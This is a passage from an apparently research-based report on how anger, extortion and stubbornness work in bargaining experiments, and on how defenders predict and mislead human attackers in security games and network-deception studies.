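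In the experiment where 114 students could only make an offer, they offered an angry recipient four more chips than a happy one. Each chip was worth 10 cents to the student and 5 cents to the recipient, so the angry recipient gained about 20 cents. The students thought he would insist on about 57 chips, compared with 51 for a happy recipient. They offered him more even though they were also angrier at him.

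In a second experiment, 106 students could tell the recipient what the chips were worth to them. If the recipient already knew, everyone told the truth. If he didn't, a student could claim that a chip was worth 5 cents to both of them, so that an even split of the chips would look fair although it gave the student twice as much money. Of the students who had this chance, 17 of the 26 with an angry recipient lied, compared with 9 of the 26 with a happy one.

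Students who lied thought the recipient would accept about 46 chips, while those who told the truth thought he would need about 57. Lying was therefore a cheaper way to satisfy an angry recipient than giving him more. Students facing an angry recipient were more worried about a refusal when they chose what to tell him, but less worried by the time they made their offers. Their offers to him were worth about €2.50, compared with €2.88 for a happy recipient.

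In the remaining experiment, 103 students divided chips that were worth the same to both sides, and the researchers varied how much a refusal could reduce both shares. If a refusal cut the shares by only 10 per cent, students offered the angry recipient about 13 fewer chips than the happy one. They still thought the angry recipient had a higher minimum and expected him to refuse, but a refusal would have reduced their own share only slightly. With a split of 67 chips to 33, the student would still have had about 60 and the recipient about 30. van Dijk and colleagues found that the low offers in this condition followed the students' own anger. When a refusal could wipe out both shares, students restrained that anger.

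Anger also did not raise offers in this experiment when a refusal would have destroyed everything, even though it should have helped most in that case. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that an even split was too obvious to argue with because the chips were worth the same to both sides. If they are right, anger helps mainly when people can disagree about what is fair.

Every comparison was between an angry recipient and a happy one, so the students may have offered an angry recipient more than usual or a happy one less. Testing whether an angry recipient gets better offers than a calculating one would also require a calm recipient. The students were about 20 years old on average, received €6 whatever they did, and had no reason to expect to deal with the recipient again. A professional negotiator who has often seen people fake anger might react differently.

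### Repeating the experiments

The basic finding that people concede more to an angry opponent has held up fairly well. Pollmann and colleagues (2017), in *A successful direct replication of Van Kleef*, independently repeated the 2004 work and got almost the same pattern of results. They judged the effect to be medium-sized but noted that less exact replications had produced mixed results.

The finding that anger backfires when a refusal does little damage has held up less well in replications. Skorb and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the experiment in three ways, one of them online. The effect averaged a ninth of its original size and was statistically significant in only one of the three. They concluded that there may be a small effect in some settings, but found little evidence of a large one that holds across settings. FORRT's online record of replications lists three attempts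 to replicate *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining*. Two failed and one had mixed results. Two of the three attempts come from the same Many Labs project, so the three aren't fully independent.

Anger is still probably useless against someone who has nothing to fear from it. The replications only cast doubt on whether people punish a powerless opponent for being angry. I can't tell from these results whether students today are calmer or whether the original effect was partly due to chance.

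*The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023), one of two reviews that pooled the wider literature, combined 185 results from 67 papers with 15,462 participants. After a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished, anger increased concessions modestly, by 0.26 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.42. If concessions follow a bell curve, someone facing an angry person would concede more than someone in the comparison group about 57 per cent of the time.

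The same analysis found a larger disadvantage to anger, which reduced helpful behaviour towards others by 0.55 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues also found that people thought the angry person less competent and the situation less fair. The effects varied with the culture of the person facing the anger and with the balance of power between the two sides, so results from Dutch students may not apply elsewhere.

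*The effects of emotional expressions in negotiation* (Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2020) pooled 64 studies from three decades and examined why people concede. It found that they did so partly because they inferred that the other side was tough and had a high minimum, and partly because of their own emotional reactions. Van Dijk and colleagues explained their own results in broadly the same way.

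### Real anger and faked anger

Experiments that use angry messages from a computer program can show how people respond to anger, but not how anger affects the person who feels it. A person may pretend to be angry while calm, and real anger may lead to worse decisions.

In 2013, Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef reported that people demanded more from an opponent whose anger looked fake than from one who showed no emotion, because they trusted the angry opponent less. Anger that looked genuine lowered demands compared with showing no emotion. If this holds generally, a calculating person can pass for an avenger only if he is a good actor, which gives real anger some of the protection from mimicry that Frank's theory requires.

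In the three studies in *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* (2023), negotiators who faked anger also felt worse about themselves and less satisfied overall, partly because of guilt. Hunsaker, in *Anger and Moral Emotions in Negotiation*, argues that researchers should therefore distinguish strategic anger from authentic anger. Guilt isn't a material loss, but it may discourage people from using the tactic again.

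Strong feelings can also affect how far ahead people think. In *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017) measured emotional arousal by skin conductance while people bargained with an opponent whose power was changing. People generally rejected offers when they expected the opponent to become stronger. Theories of war predict this, because it may be better to fight now if you expect a rival to take nearly everything later. But people who were more aroused by a large shift in power were less able to reason this way.

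An opponent could use this. Suppose two players divide $10 today and another $10 tomorrow, when the second player will be strong enough to take $9 of it. The first player can accept an offer today or fight. Fighting costs him $4 and gives him an even chance of winning all $20, so it is worth $6 to him (half of $20, minus $4). If he thinks ahead, he accepts only if he is offered at least $5 today, because he will get just $1 tomorrow. If he thinks only about today, fighting seems to be worth $1 (half of $10, minus $4), so he accepts anything better than that. An opponent who knows this can offer him just over $1 today, which leaves him with little more than $2 over the two days instead of $6.

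Arousal makes this player less likely to fight, while anger makes the avenger more likely to. The two sides combined may still be better off without a fight, since fighting wastes money. Skin conductance can't distinguish anger from fear or excitement, so Renshon and colleagues' results are about strong feeling in general.

### Bargaining with a real person

A computer program sends the same angry messages whatever the participant does, and it is unaffected by how the deal turns out. In *Tactical anger in negotiation*, Jang and Bottom (2022) instead had pairs of real people negotiate over several issues at once, where both could gain by conceding on the issues they cared less about. Anger generally reduced trust and made the two sides worse at carrying out their agreement, so negotiators who expressed anger ended up with less.

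This is consistent with the finding that people concede to anger. A builder might shout at a client until she agrees to a higher fee, and then find that she checks every invoice and pays late. Timing may matter too. *Getting off to a “Hot” Start* (2022) found in two studies that anger damaged relations with the other side, and did more damage late in a negotiation than early on. The builder would probably do better to shout at the first meeting than on the day they sign the contract. He would also have less to lose by shouting if he never had to see the client again.

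## Experiments: programs that extort or refuse to move

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose an unfair split, taking most of the gains from cooperation without anger or spoken threats. The easiest victim is a player who cares only about raising his own score. Game theorists had generally assumed that neither side could impose such a split, because the other could respond by refusing to cooperate in the next round.

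### How the extortion works

In Press and Dyson's main example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The extortioner's chance of cooperating in each round depends only on what happened in the previous round.

| Last round | Chance that she cooperates next | Change in her cooperation | Her gain minus three times his |
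|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| She cooperated, he defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player's gain here is the player's score minus 1, the score for mutual defection. The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, so after both players cooperate, her cooperation falls from 1 to 22/26.

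Each number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it. Over a long game, the changes in her cooperation have to average zero, because her chance of cooperating must stay between 0 and 1. The last column must then average zero too, so she gains three times as much as he does, however he plays. Press and Dyson call this multiple the extortion factor.

He can still raise both their scores by cooperating more. If he never cooperates, they average 1 each. If he cooperates at random half the time, he averages 1.52 and she averages 2.56. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so he averages about 1.91 and she about 3.73. He does best by cooperating every time, although most of the benefit goes to her.

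Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner playing against a victim who kept making small changes to his strategy that raised his score. With an extortion factor of 5, he reached full cooperation in every run and ended with 1.59 to her 3.94, though they didn't prove that this always happens. They also proved that a longer memory gives him no advantage over her. There is a limit to how much she can extort, because as the extortion factor grows, his best score falls towards 1 and he no longer has a reason to cooperate.

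He might do better by refusing if she is willing to change her strategy. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, with the extortioner as the proposer. By refusing altogether, he loses about 0.91 a round compared with giving in. If she then switches to fair cooperation, he gets 3 a round instead of 1.91, so he would recover the losses from 60 rounds of refusal after 50 rounds of fair play. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, he loses by refusing.

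A purely instrumental player can also make this calculation. The victim in the simulation is a short-sighted version of that player, who never considers that his own behaviour might change his opponent's.

### People against extortion programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. The payoffs were the same as Press and Dyson's, with each point worth 10 cents. The strong extortion program had an extortion factor of 3, and the mild one 1.5. The other two programs were generous, so whenever a pair fell short of full cooperation, the program lost more than the student.

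| Program | Program earned per round | Student earned per round | Student's long-run earnings from always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 cents | 12.8 cents | 19 cents |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 cents | 16.5 cents | 25 cents |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents | 26.0 cents | 30 cents |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents | 28.0 cents | 30 cents |

No student earned more than the extortion program they played. But both extortion programs earned less than both generous ones, because students cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds against the extortion programs, compared with 67.7 per cent against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortion program never cooperated, while only one of the 30 facing a generous program never did.

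These refusals cost both sides money. None of the 16 students who faced strong extortion averaged more than 17 cents a round. On average, they earned about 6 cents a round less than they would have by always cooperating, or roughly €3.50 each over the game. The program lost about three times as much, compared with the roughly 37 cents a round it would have earned from a fully cooperative student.

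The students gained nothing by giving up this money because the program couldn't change. But suppose an opponent who wanted money had known how they behaved and could choose among the four programs. She would have picked a generous one, and the students would have earned 26 to 28 cents a round. Against a calculating player, known to cooperate whenever it raised his own score, she would have picked strong extortion and left him with about 19 cents. By the measure used in this report, the students' visible readiness to refuse would have protected them.

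It isn't clear how much of the refusal came from anger. Manfred Milinski told the Max Planck Society, in *Extortioners are only temporarily successful*, that many of the students were extremely frustrated and developed "real feelings of hatred" towards their unknown opponent. More than half said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. But the students also tended to copy their opponents, cooperating 81.1 per cent of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0 per cent after it defected. Since the extortion programs defected more often, a calm person with this habit would also have cooperated less with them.

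Money doesn't explain the pattern. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cooperating in an extra 10 per cent of rounds earned a student 1.7 cents a round against mild extortion, but only 0.6 cents against strong generosity. Yet the students cooperated far more with the generous program. McAvoy and colleagues found, in data from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that selfish learning couldn't explain how people behaved when fairness conflicted with earning more.

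People refuse less when refusing is obviously pointless. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found that extortion earned more than generosity if the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. This fits the idea that people calculate, and refuse only opponents who might change, but they may also be less angry at a machine, as Crockett and colleagues' results suggest.

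### Extorting for a bonus

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had 102 students play in pairs for 49 rounds, with the same payoffs. In some pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 per cent more than the other. In others, either player could win the bonus, and the remaining pairs had no bonus.

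Students cooperated in about 55 per cent of rounds without a bonus and 35 per cent with one. When only one player in each pair could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players got the necessary lead, while only 2 of their 18 partners got that far ahead. When players seemed to be extorting their partners, the partners often defected in response, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in pairs without a bonus, but the bonus more than made up the difference.

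An extortioner had good reason not to give in. In pairs where only one player could win the €10 bonus, players averaged 18.9 cents a round, or about €9.30 over the game, while full cooperation would have paid €14.70. Even if a partner's resistance cost an extortioner the full €5.40 difference, the bonus was worth more. Refusal deters an opponent only if she wants what the refuser can withhold, and these extortioners wanted to finish ahead.

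Becks and Milinski identified the extortioners after the games, partly by checking who had earned at least 10 per cent more than their partner. They acknowledge that these players weren't extortioners in Press and Dyson's strict sense. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that people discover Press and Dyson's strategies for themselves than that a prize for winning makes people harder to discipline.

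Extortion also pays when the victim is in a weaker position. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave some players more power than others. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents and their victims earned 16.1, whereas both players earned 22.1 when the powerful one didn't extort. The victims showed no sign of cooperating less. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and in other games their attempts just destroyed cooperation.

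People may also appoint someone else to do the extorting. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) found that voters favoured representatives who mainly pursued their own group's success and left other groups to make up the missing contributions.

### Stubborn bargainers

An extortioner sometimes cooperates to keep her victim interested, while a stubborn bargainer names her share and waits. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied what happens when each side thinks the other might be stubborn. A stubborn player in their model always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less. The other players are calculating but impatient.

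A calculating player gains by pretending to be stubborn. If he admits he would settle for less while his opponent might still be stubborn, she can wait for him to give in. So both players hold out, each hoping the other will concede first, as in the two-sided version of Kreps and Wilson's model.

Suppose a brother and sister have to divide $100, each demands $60, and a day's delay makes any sum worth 1 per cent less to them. The brother can have $40 now by giving in, so waiting a day costs him 40 cents. If his sister gives in, he gets $60, which is $20 more. A 2 per cent chance that she concedes that day is just enough to make waiting worthwhile. In equilibrium, each sibling concedes at exactly this rate, which keeps the other undecided between waiting and giving in. The general formula, in the notation of Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), is

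λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

λᵢ is the rate at which player *i* concedes, rⱼ is the other player's impatience, and αᵢ and αⱼ are the shares they demand. For the siblings, this gives 0.01 × 0.4/0.2, or 2 per cent a day.

If each sibling has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, half of their disputes last longer than about 17 days. A calculating sibling gets $40 on average, the same as from giving in at once, and delay wastes about $20 of the $100. Two equally patient siblings known to be calculating would split the money about evenly, so a small chance of stubbornness costs each of them about $10.

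Stubborn siblings average about $39.55, 45 cents less than the calculating siblings who imitate them, because they never give up on a hopeless dispute. After about 150 days, every calculating player has given in, so anyone still holding out must be stubborn. Two stubborn siblings never agree, though they face each other in only one dispute in 400.

It helps to seem more stubborn than the other side. If the sister has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn and her brother has 5 per cent, a calculating brother has to give in often enough at the start that half of all disputes end immediately. She then averages $50 if she is calculating, while he still averages $40. Demanding more can help the other side. If both have a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn but he demands $70 instead of $60, he gives in at once about 53 per cent of the time. His average stays at $40, and hers rises to about $46.

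Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as stubborn people become very rare. If players can also choose among many possible demands, the split then depends on their relative patience. A player who is half as impatient as her opponent gets about two-thirds of the money.

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in a laboratory by adding bargainers programmed never to lower their demands. As the model predicts, some people imitated them. Others opened by asking only for what a stubborn opponent would leave them. However, aggressive demands were more common and disputes lasted longer than the model predicts. People may have become angry when an opponent wouldn't move, but they may also have overestimated how many opponents would eventually give in.

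Imitation also depends on what people know about each other. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that men were more likely than women to imitate stubborn players when nobody knew the other side's gender. The difference disappeared when players knew each other's gender, which is hard to explain if imitation simply reflects a stubborn temperament.

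### Refusing without anger

The extortioner and the stubborn bargainer both benefit from inflexibility because it forces the other side to adapt. Both also do badly against their own kind, since two extortioners end up defecting against each other and two stubborn bargainers never agree. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortion succeeds in theory only if extortioners stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents do.

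A calm player can also refuse, and can lose less by doing so than an angry one. Press and Dyson's victim, for example, only has to hold the extortioner slightly below the 3 points a round she could get from fair cooperation. If he cooperates at random in 63 per cent of rounds, she averages about 2.9 and he averages about 1.64. He loses 0.27 points a round compared with giving in, whereas he would lose 0.91 by refusing altogether. If she wants a higher score and realises that he will cooperate fully with a fair partner, she should stop extorting him. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) studies "unbending" strategies, which resist extortion and can encourage fairness. The students who faced strong extortion went much further than they needed to, since they held the program to 19.2 cents when fair cooperation would have paid it 30.

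The calm player's opponent may try to outlast him. If she holds out long enough, he will conclude that she won't change and will have no reason to keep refusing. Anger might keep him going, as it may have done for the students who were still refusing after 50 rounds. In Abreu and Gul's model, he doesn't need to be angry as long as his opponent thinks he might be stubborn. But if the sister knows for certain that her brother is calculating, and he thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that she is stubborn, he gives in at once and she gets her $60.

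## Experiments: predicting and misleading human attackers

Unlike a bargainer, who mostly needs to know whether the other side will refuse, someone guarding a building needs to know where a thief will strike. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have tested whether defenders do better if they account for human attackers' mistakes. More recently, researchers have tried to cause such mistakes in people who break into computer networks.

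### The security game

In a security game, a defender has more targets to protect than guards, so she moves the guards at random. An attacker watches long enough to learn how often each target has a guard, but not where the guards will be on a particular night. He then chooses one target to attack.

Suppose the owner of two warehouses has one guard. A burglar can take $9,000 worth of goods from the north warehouse or $3,000 worth from the south, but he gets nothing if he meets the guard. If the guard spends a fraction *c* of nights in the north, the burglar averages 9,000(1 − *c*) dollars there and 3,000*c* dollars in the south. When *c* is 75 per cent, he averages $2,250 at either warehouse. The owner can't do better against a purely instrumental burglar, because having the guard spend more nights at one warehouse would raise the burglar's average at the other.

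Real burglars may not do this sum exactly. In 1995, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a rule called quantal response, under which people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one:

probability of attacking target *i* = exp(λUᵢ) / (sum of exp(λUⱼ) over all targets *j*).

Uᵢ is the attacker's average payoff from target *i*, and λ measures how closely his choices follow his payoffs. If λ is zero, he picks at random. As λ grows, he comes closer to always picking the best target.

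Suppose the burglar has a λ of 0.2, with payoffs in thousands of dollars. If the owner knows this, she can keep the guard in the north on 95 per cent of nights. The south warehouse is then worth $2,850 to the burglar and the north one only $450, but he still goes north 38 per cent of the time, so he averages about $1,930.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a later version of the rule, based on subjective utility. The attacker gives each target a score, which replaces λUᵢ in the formula:

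w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

Coverage is the chance that the target has a guard, and the penalty is what the attacker suffers if the guard catches him. A purely instrumental attacker would multiply each reward by his chance of getting it. The attacker in this model instead adds up weighted pros and cons, and researchers estimate the weights from people's past choices.

For example, suppose the burglar puts a weight of −4 on coverage and 0.5 on each $1,000 of reward. If the guard is in the north on 75 per cent of nights, the north warehouse scores 1.5 and the south one 0.5, so the burglar goes north about 73 per cent of the time. An owner who knows these weights does best by keeping the guard in the north seven nights in eight, which leaves the burglar with an average of $1,875.

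A goal-fixated burglar does worst. Perhaps he used to work in the north warehouse and won't rob anywhere else. Once the owner knows this, she can leave the guard there every night.

| Burglar | Average haul if the owner assumes he is purely instrumental | Average haul if the owner knows how he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Purely instrumental | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| Quantal response | $2,250 | $1,930 |
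| Subjective utility | $2,250 | $1,875 |
| Fixated on the north warehouse | $2,250 | $0 |

As long as the owner splits the guard's time 75 to 25, both warehouses are worth the same to a burglar, so none of these burglars loses anything by his habits. As in other zero-sum games, a player's habit hurts him only when his opponent knows about it and adjusts.

Adjusting is a gamble, as it was against the player who favoured rock. Keeping the guard in the north on 95 per cent of nights saves the owner about $320 against the quantal burglar but costs her an extra $600 against a calculating one, so she should do it only if she is at least 65 per cent sure she faces the quantal burglar.

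### Errors and grudges that hurt the defender

An attacker's mistakes can also harm a defender who hasn't allowed for them. Suppose a burglary in the north warehouse also destroys records worth $4,000 to the owner and nothing to the burglar. If the guard is there on 75 per cent of nights, a burglary attempt costs the owner $3,250 on average in the north and $2,250 in the south, although the burglar gains $2,250 on average from either.

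Standard theory assumes that he will go south, because she can make the south slightly more attractive to him by guarding the north very slightly more often. The quantal burglar barely notices such a small difference. He goes north about half the time, so she loses an average of about $2,750, and he gains nothing from his carelessness.

*Beyond Best Response* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model of attacks on computer networks. Misjudging the attacker mattered mainly when it affected which of several equally attractive targets he chose. The defender gained only modestly from allowing for the attacker's errors, and the estimates of attackers' rationality came from experiments on physical security, not from hackers.

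With the guard's time split 75 to 25, a burglar with a grudge would go north, because he could add $1,000 to the owner's losses at no cost to himself. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, introduces a method called MATCH, which limits how much extra damage an attacker can do for each dollar of his own that he gives up.

If the limit is one dollar of extra damage for each dollar the burglar gives up, the owner keeps the guard in the north on about 79 per cent of nights. Going north instead of south then costs the burglar about $430 and does about $430 of extra damage. The owner doesn't need to know whether the burglar is spiteful, careless or confused. This protection raises her loss to a calculating burglar from $2,250 to about $2,360.

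### Tests with people

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes experiments from 2009 in which Pita, Jain and colleagues had people play the attacker after only a limited look at the defender's strategy. The defender did better with a strategy that accounted for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to their starting guess. In a security game, the natural starting guess is that every target is equally likely to have a guard.

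In the warehouse example, suppose the burglar's estimate always lies halfway between 50 per cent and the true probability. If the guard is in the north on 99 per cent of nights, the burglar estimates 74.5 per cent. He expects about $2,295 from the north and $2,235 from the south, so he goes north, where he actually averages $90. He wants money as much as any other burglar, but he chooses badly because he has misread the odds.

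For a while, defenders seemed to do better by not predicting the attacker's mistakes. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues reported that MATCH, which makes no such predictions, significantly outperformed quantal response, even when researchers had a lot of data on how people behaved.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which a defender who used the subjective-utility model did significantly better than one who used MATCH. The attackers included security intelligence experts and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experts behaved more rationally than the online workers, and the subjective-utility defender's advantage over MATCH was smaller against them, but she still did better than a defender who assumed perfect rationality.

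*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also found that subjective utility modelled people's choices significantly better than plain quantal response did. People distorted probabilities, but not in the way predicted by prospect theory, a leading account of decisions under risk.

These experiments are good evidence that defenders can benefit from a realistic model of how people choose. They are weaker evidence that the attackers were exploitable, because they measured each method's success by the defender's results. In the example with the records, better guarding could save the owner money without costing the burglar any. The players also had no reason to be angry with the defender, and none of them risked prison.

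### When attackers adapt

A model based on an attacker's past choices can go out of date. If the owner keeps the guard in the north on 95 per cent of nights, the quantal burglar fails on 19 out of 20 visits there. After a few failures, he may go south every time, where he averages $2,850. If the owner keeps relying on her old estimate of his behaviour, she ends up worse off than if she had assumed from the start that he was calculating.

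In 2015, Kar and colleagues had the same people play a security game repeatedly over several weeks. They argued that earlier models had neglected how people change their targets after an attack succeeds or fails, and they showed the advantages of a model that included these changes. The early attacks also revealed little about how people would respond to combinations of guards and rewards they hadn't yet seen, so collecting more of the same data didn't solve the problem.

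An attacker could also fake a habit, like the pretender in rock-paper-scissors. If the burglar convinces the owner that he is fixated on the north warehouse, she will leave the guard there every night, and he can take $3,000 from the south one.

Real-world deployments have provided little evidence about exploiting attackers' errors. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, note that most deployed systems assumed perfectly rational attackers. Their examples are ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS, which American agencies have used to plan airport security and assign air marshals to flights. Terrorist attacks on airports are also so rare that a year without one is little evidence that a patrol schedule worked.

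Poaching offers more data, because rangers can change their patrols periodically and see how poachers respond. Researchers have used both quantal response and subjective utility to model poachers' behavior. Even with this data, finding fewer snares on a patrol route might mean only that the poachers have moved elsewhere.

### Decoys in computer networks

People who break into a computer network usually know little about it, so a defender can plant false information for them to find. In the Tularosa study, which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues described in 2018, more than 130 professional security testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses, attacked a network over two days. The experimenters varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they warned the testers about deception.

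*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker et al., 2025) reports that decoys could delay the testers and waste their effort, especially when the experimenters had told them that deception might be present. This helps defenders, but it isn't clear evidence of irrationality, because a purely instrumental attacker who hears that some machines are fake should also slow down and check.

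Kimberly Ferguson-Walter later became the manager of ReSCIND, a research programme that aims to exploit attackers' psychological weaknesses. It is run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* (2023), she said that decoys in her own earlier experiments had often slowed and confused experienced testers and set off alerts that revealed the testers' presence. Independent results would be more convincing, because she was citing her own work in support of a programme she runs.

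According to IARPA's *ReSCIND*, the programme began in 2023, lasts 45 months and has carried out more than 20 studies with human participants. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) mentions one with 111 computer security experts. That study looked for well-known biases in realistic security problems and found 81 per cent of them, which often measurably reduced performance.

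### The GAMBiT experiments

GAMBiT is a ReSCIND project that set out to trigger biases during an attack. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 61 skilled attackers each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated small business. The business's network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of them on a working route to the data. Forty-one attackers faced a network with planted "triggers", and the other 20 faced the same network without them.

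One trigger was a note that seemed to contain a valuable password. Using it was faster than a technical attack but less reliable. The designers expected loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, to push attackers towards the password, because the slower route would feel like a loss of time. To trigger the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of the effort already spent on it, they planted a password-protected decoy. Other triggers included user accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator powers.

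| Outcome | With triggers, compared with no triggers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How far attackers got into the network | Less far | 0.0495 |
| Share of commands aimed at machines on the working route | 49.5%, compared with 67.8% | 0.003 |
| Security alerts on one early machine | More | 0.038 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the triggers had no effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. The value for progress is only just below that, and most attackers in each condition got no further than the second of the network's 12 stages.

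The result for commands is stronger. People varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be from about 6 to 30 percentage points, but even 6 points would mean that the triggers wasted some of the attackers' effort. The groups attacked the network in different months, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

The wasted effort doesn't show that the triggers worked through biases. A false password can mislead anyone who acts on beliefs, and trying it may be a sensible gamble for an attacker who doesn't know it is false. The comparison group had no false password to try. To isolate loss aversion, the experimenters would have needed a third group whose note was equally false but didn't make the slower route feel like a loss.

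Beltz and colleagues also use loss aversion to explain opposite behaviours. They designed the password trigger expecting loss aversion to push attackers towards a risky shortcut, but their software for detecting loss aversion is designed to flag attackers who avoid risky actions. Loss aversion could have both effects in different situations, but a defender who wanted to use it would need to know in advance which effect to expect.

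Sunk cost has a clearer definition in their software. A purely instrumental attacker abandons a machine when he expects to lose more than he gains from further work on it. The biased attacker continues until the expected loss exceeds a fixed fraction of what he has already spent. If the fraction is a half, an attacker who has spent an hour on a decoy will continue as long as he expects to waste no more than another 30 minutes. After two hours, he will accept an expected loss of up to an hour. A decoy that offers small signs of progress could therefore keep him working on it longer and longer.

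The evidence that real attackers behave like this is limited. In the first round of the experiment, 18 of the 19 attackers came across the password-protected decoy and 10 interacted with it, but these counts don't show whether they stayed because of the effort they had already spent. In a later comparison, the decoy was associated with fewer security alerts and the note with the false password was associated with more.

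The fake administrator accounts didn't significantly change how often attackers used accounts of that kind. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from 33 of the attackers and found that the triggers had no significant effect on how much they used various attack techniques (p = 0.189). With so few people, the reanalysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

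Kim and colleagues found that attackers' scores on psychological tests predicted which techniques they used. For example, attackers who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking moved between machines more often and did broad scans less often. However, the counts of these actions varied more than the statistical model assumed, which can make such findings look more certain than they are. Knowing that an attacker is reflective might help a defender decide where to look for him, but it wouldn't show that his style of thinking puts him at a disadvantage.

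### Smaller experiments on particular biases

Hitaj and colleagues tested whether hackers rely too much on small samples of evidence. At security events in Bangkok and Turin, participants searched a website for a hidden piece of text, called a flag. To trigger this bias, the researchers showed them a log that mentioned a harmless page much more often than the page with the real weakness. Participants saw this log in one challenge but not in a similar one.

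The log had no significant effect on which page people tried first. In one challenge in Bangkok, the seven people who saw the log spent an average of 31 seconds on pages without a weakness, compared with about 10 seconds for the nine who didn't (p = 0.016). But times varied greatly within these small groups, so a difference of this size would not normally be significant. The analysis apparently counted each visit to a page separately, although several visits by one person aren't independent evidence.

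In Turin, 55 people tried the same challenge, and those who saw the misleading log spent less time on the page with the weakness (about 6 seconds, compared with 17). The other challenge showed no clear effect on time in either city. Hitaj and colleagues call their results slightly contradictory. Even if the effect is real, a delay of 20 seconds matters only to an attacker with very little time.

Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, studied 17 university students with experience of hacking competitions or web security. In a test of loss aversion, students who broke into one web application had to choose between keeping their reward and risking it on the next. They saw warnings that they might be caught. Loss aversion had no significant effect on whether they continued.

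The students also searched a website with eight hidden weaknesses. Some showed "satisfaction of search", meaning they stopped looking after finding something. They found 25 per cent fewer flags on average than the others. A defender might use this by putting something easy to find where attackers will look first. But people who stop early usually find less, whatever their reason, and some of the students may have stopped because they had run out of ideas.

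Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, measured loss aversion without using a trigger. They had a language model read the notes of 17 attackers and count the steps each took to keep access to machines he had already broken into. Attackers who described themselves as less willing to take risks took more of these steps, but the correlation was −0.43, with a margin of error from −0.74 to 0.03, so it could be due to chance. Taking these steps also may not show loss aversion, since an attacker could have good reason to protect his access if losing it would mean starting again.

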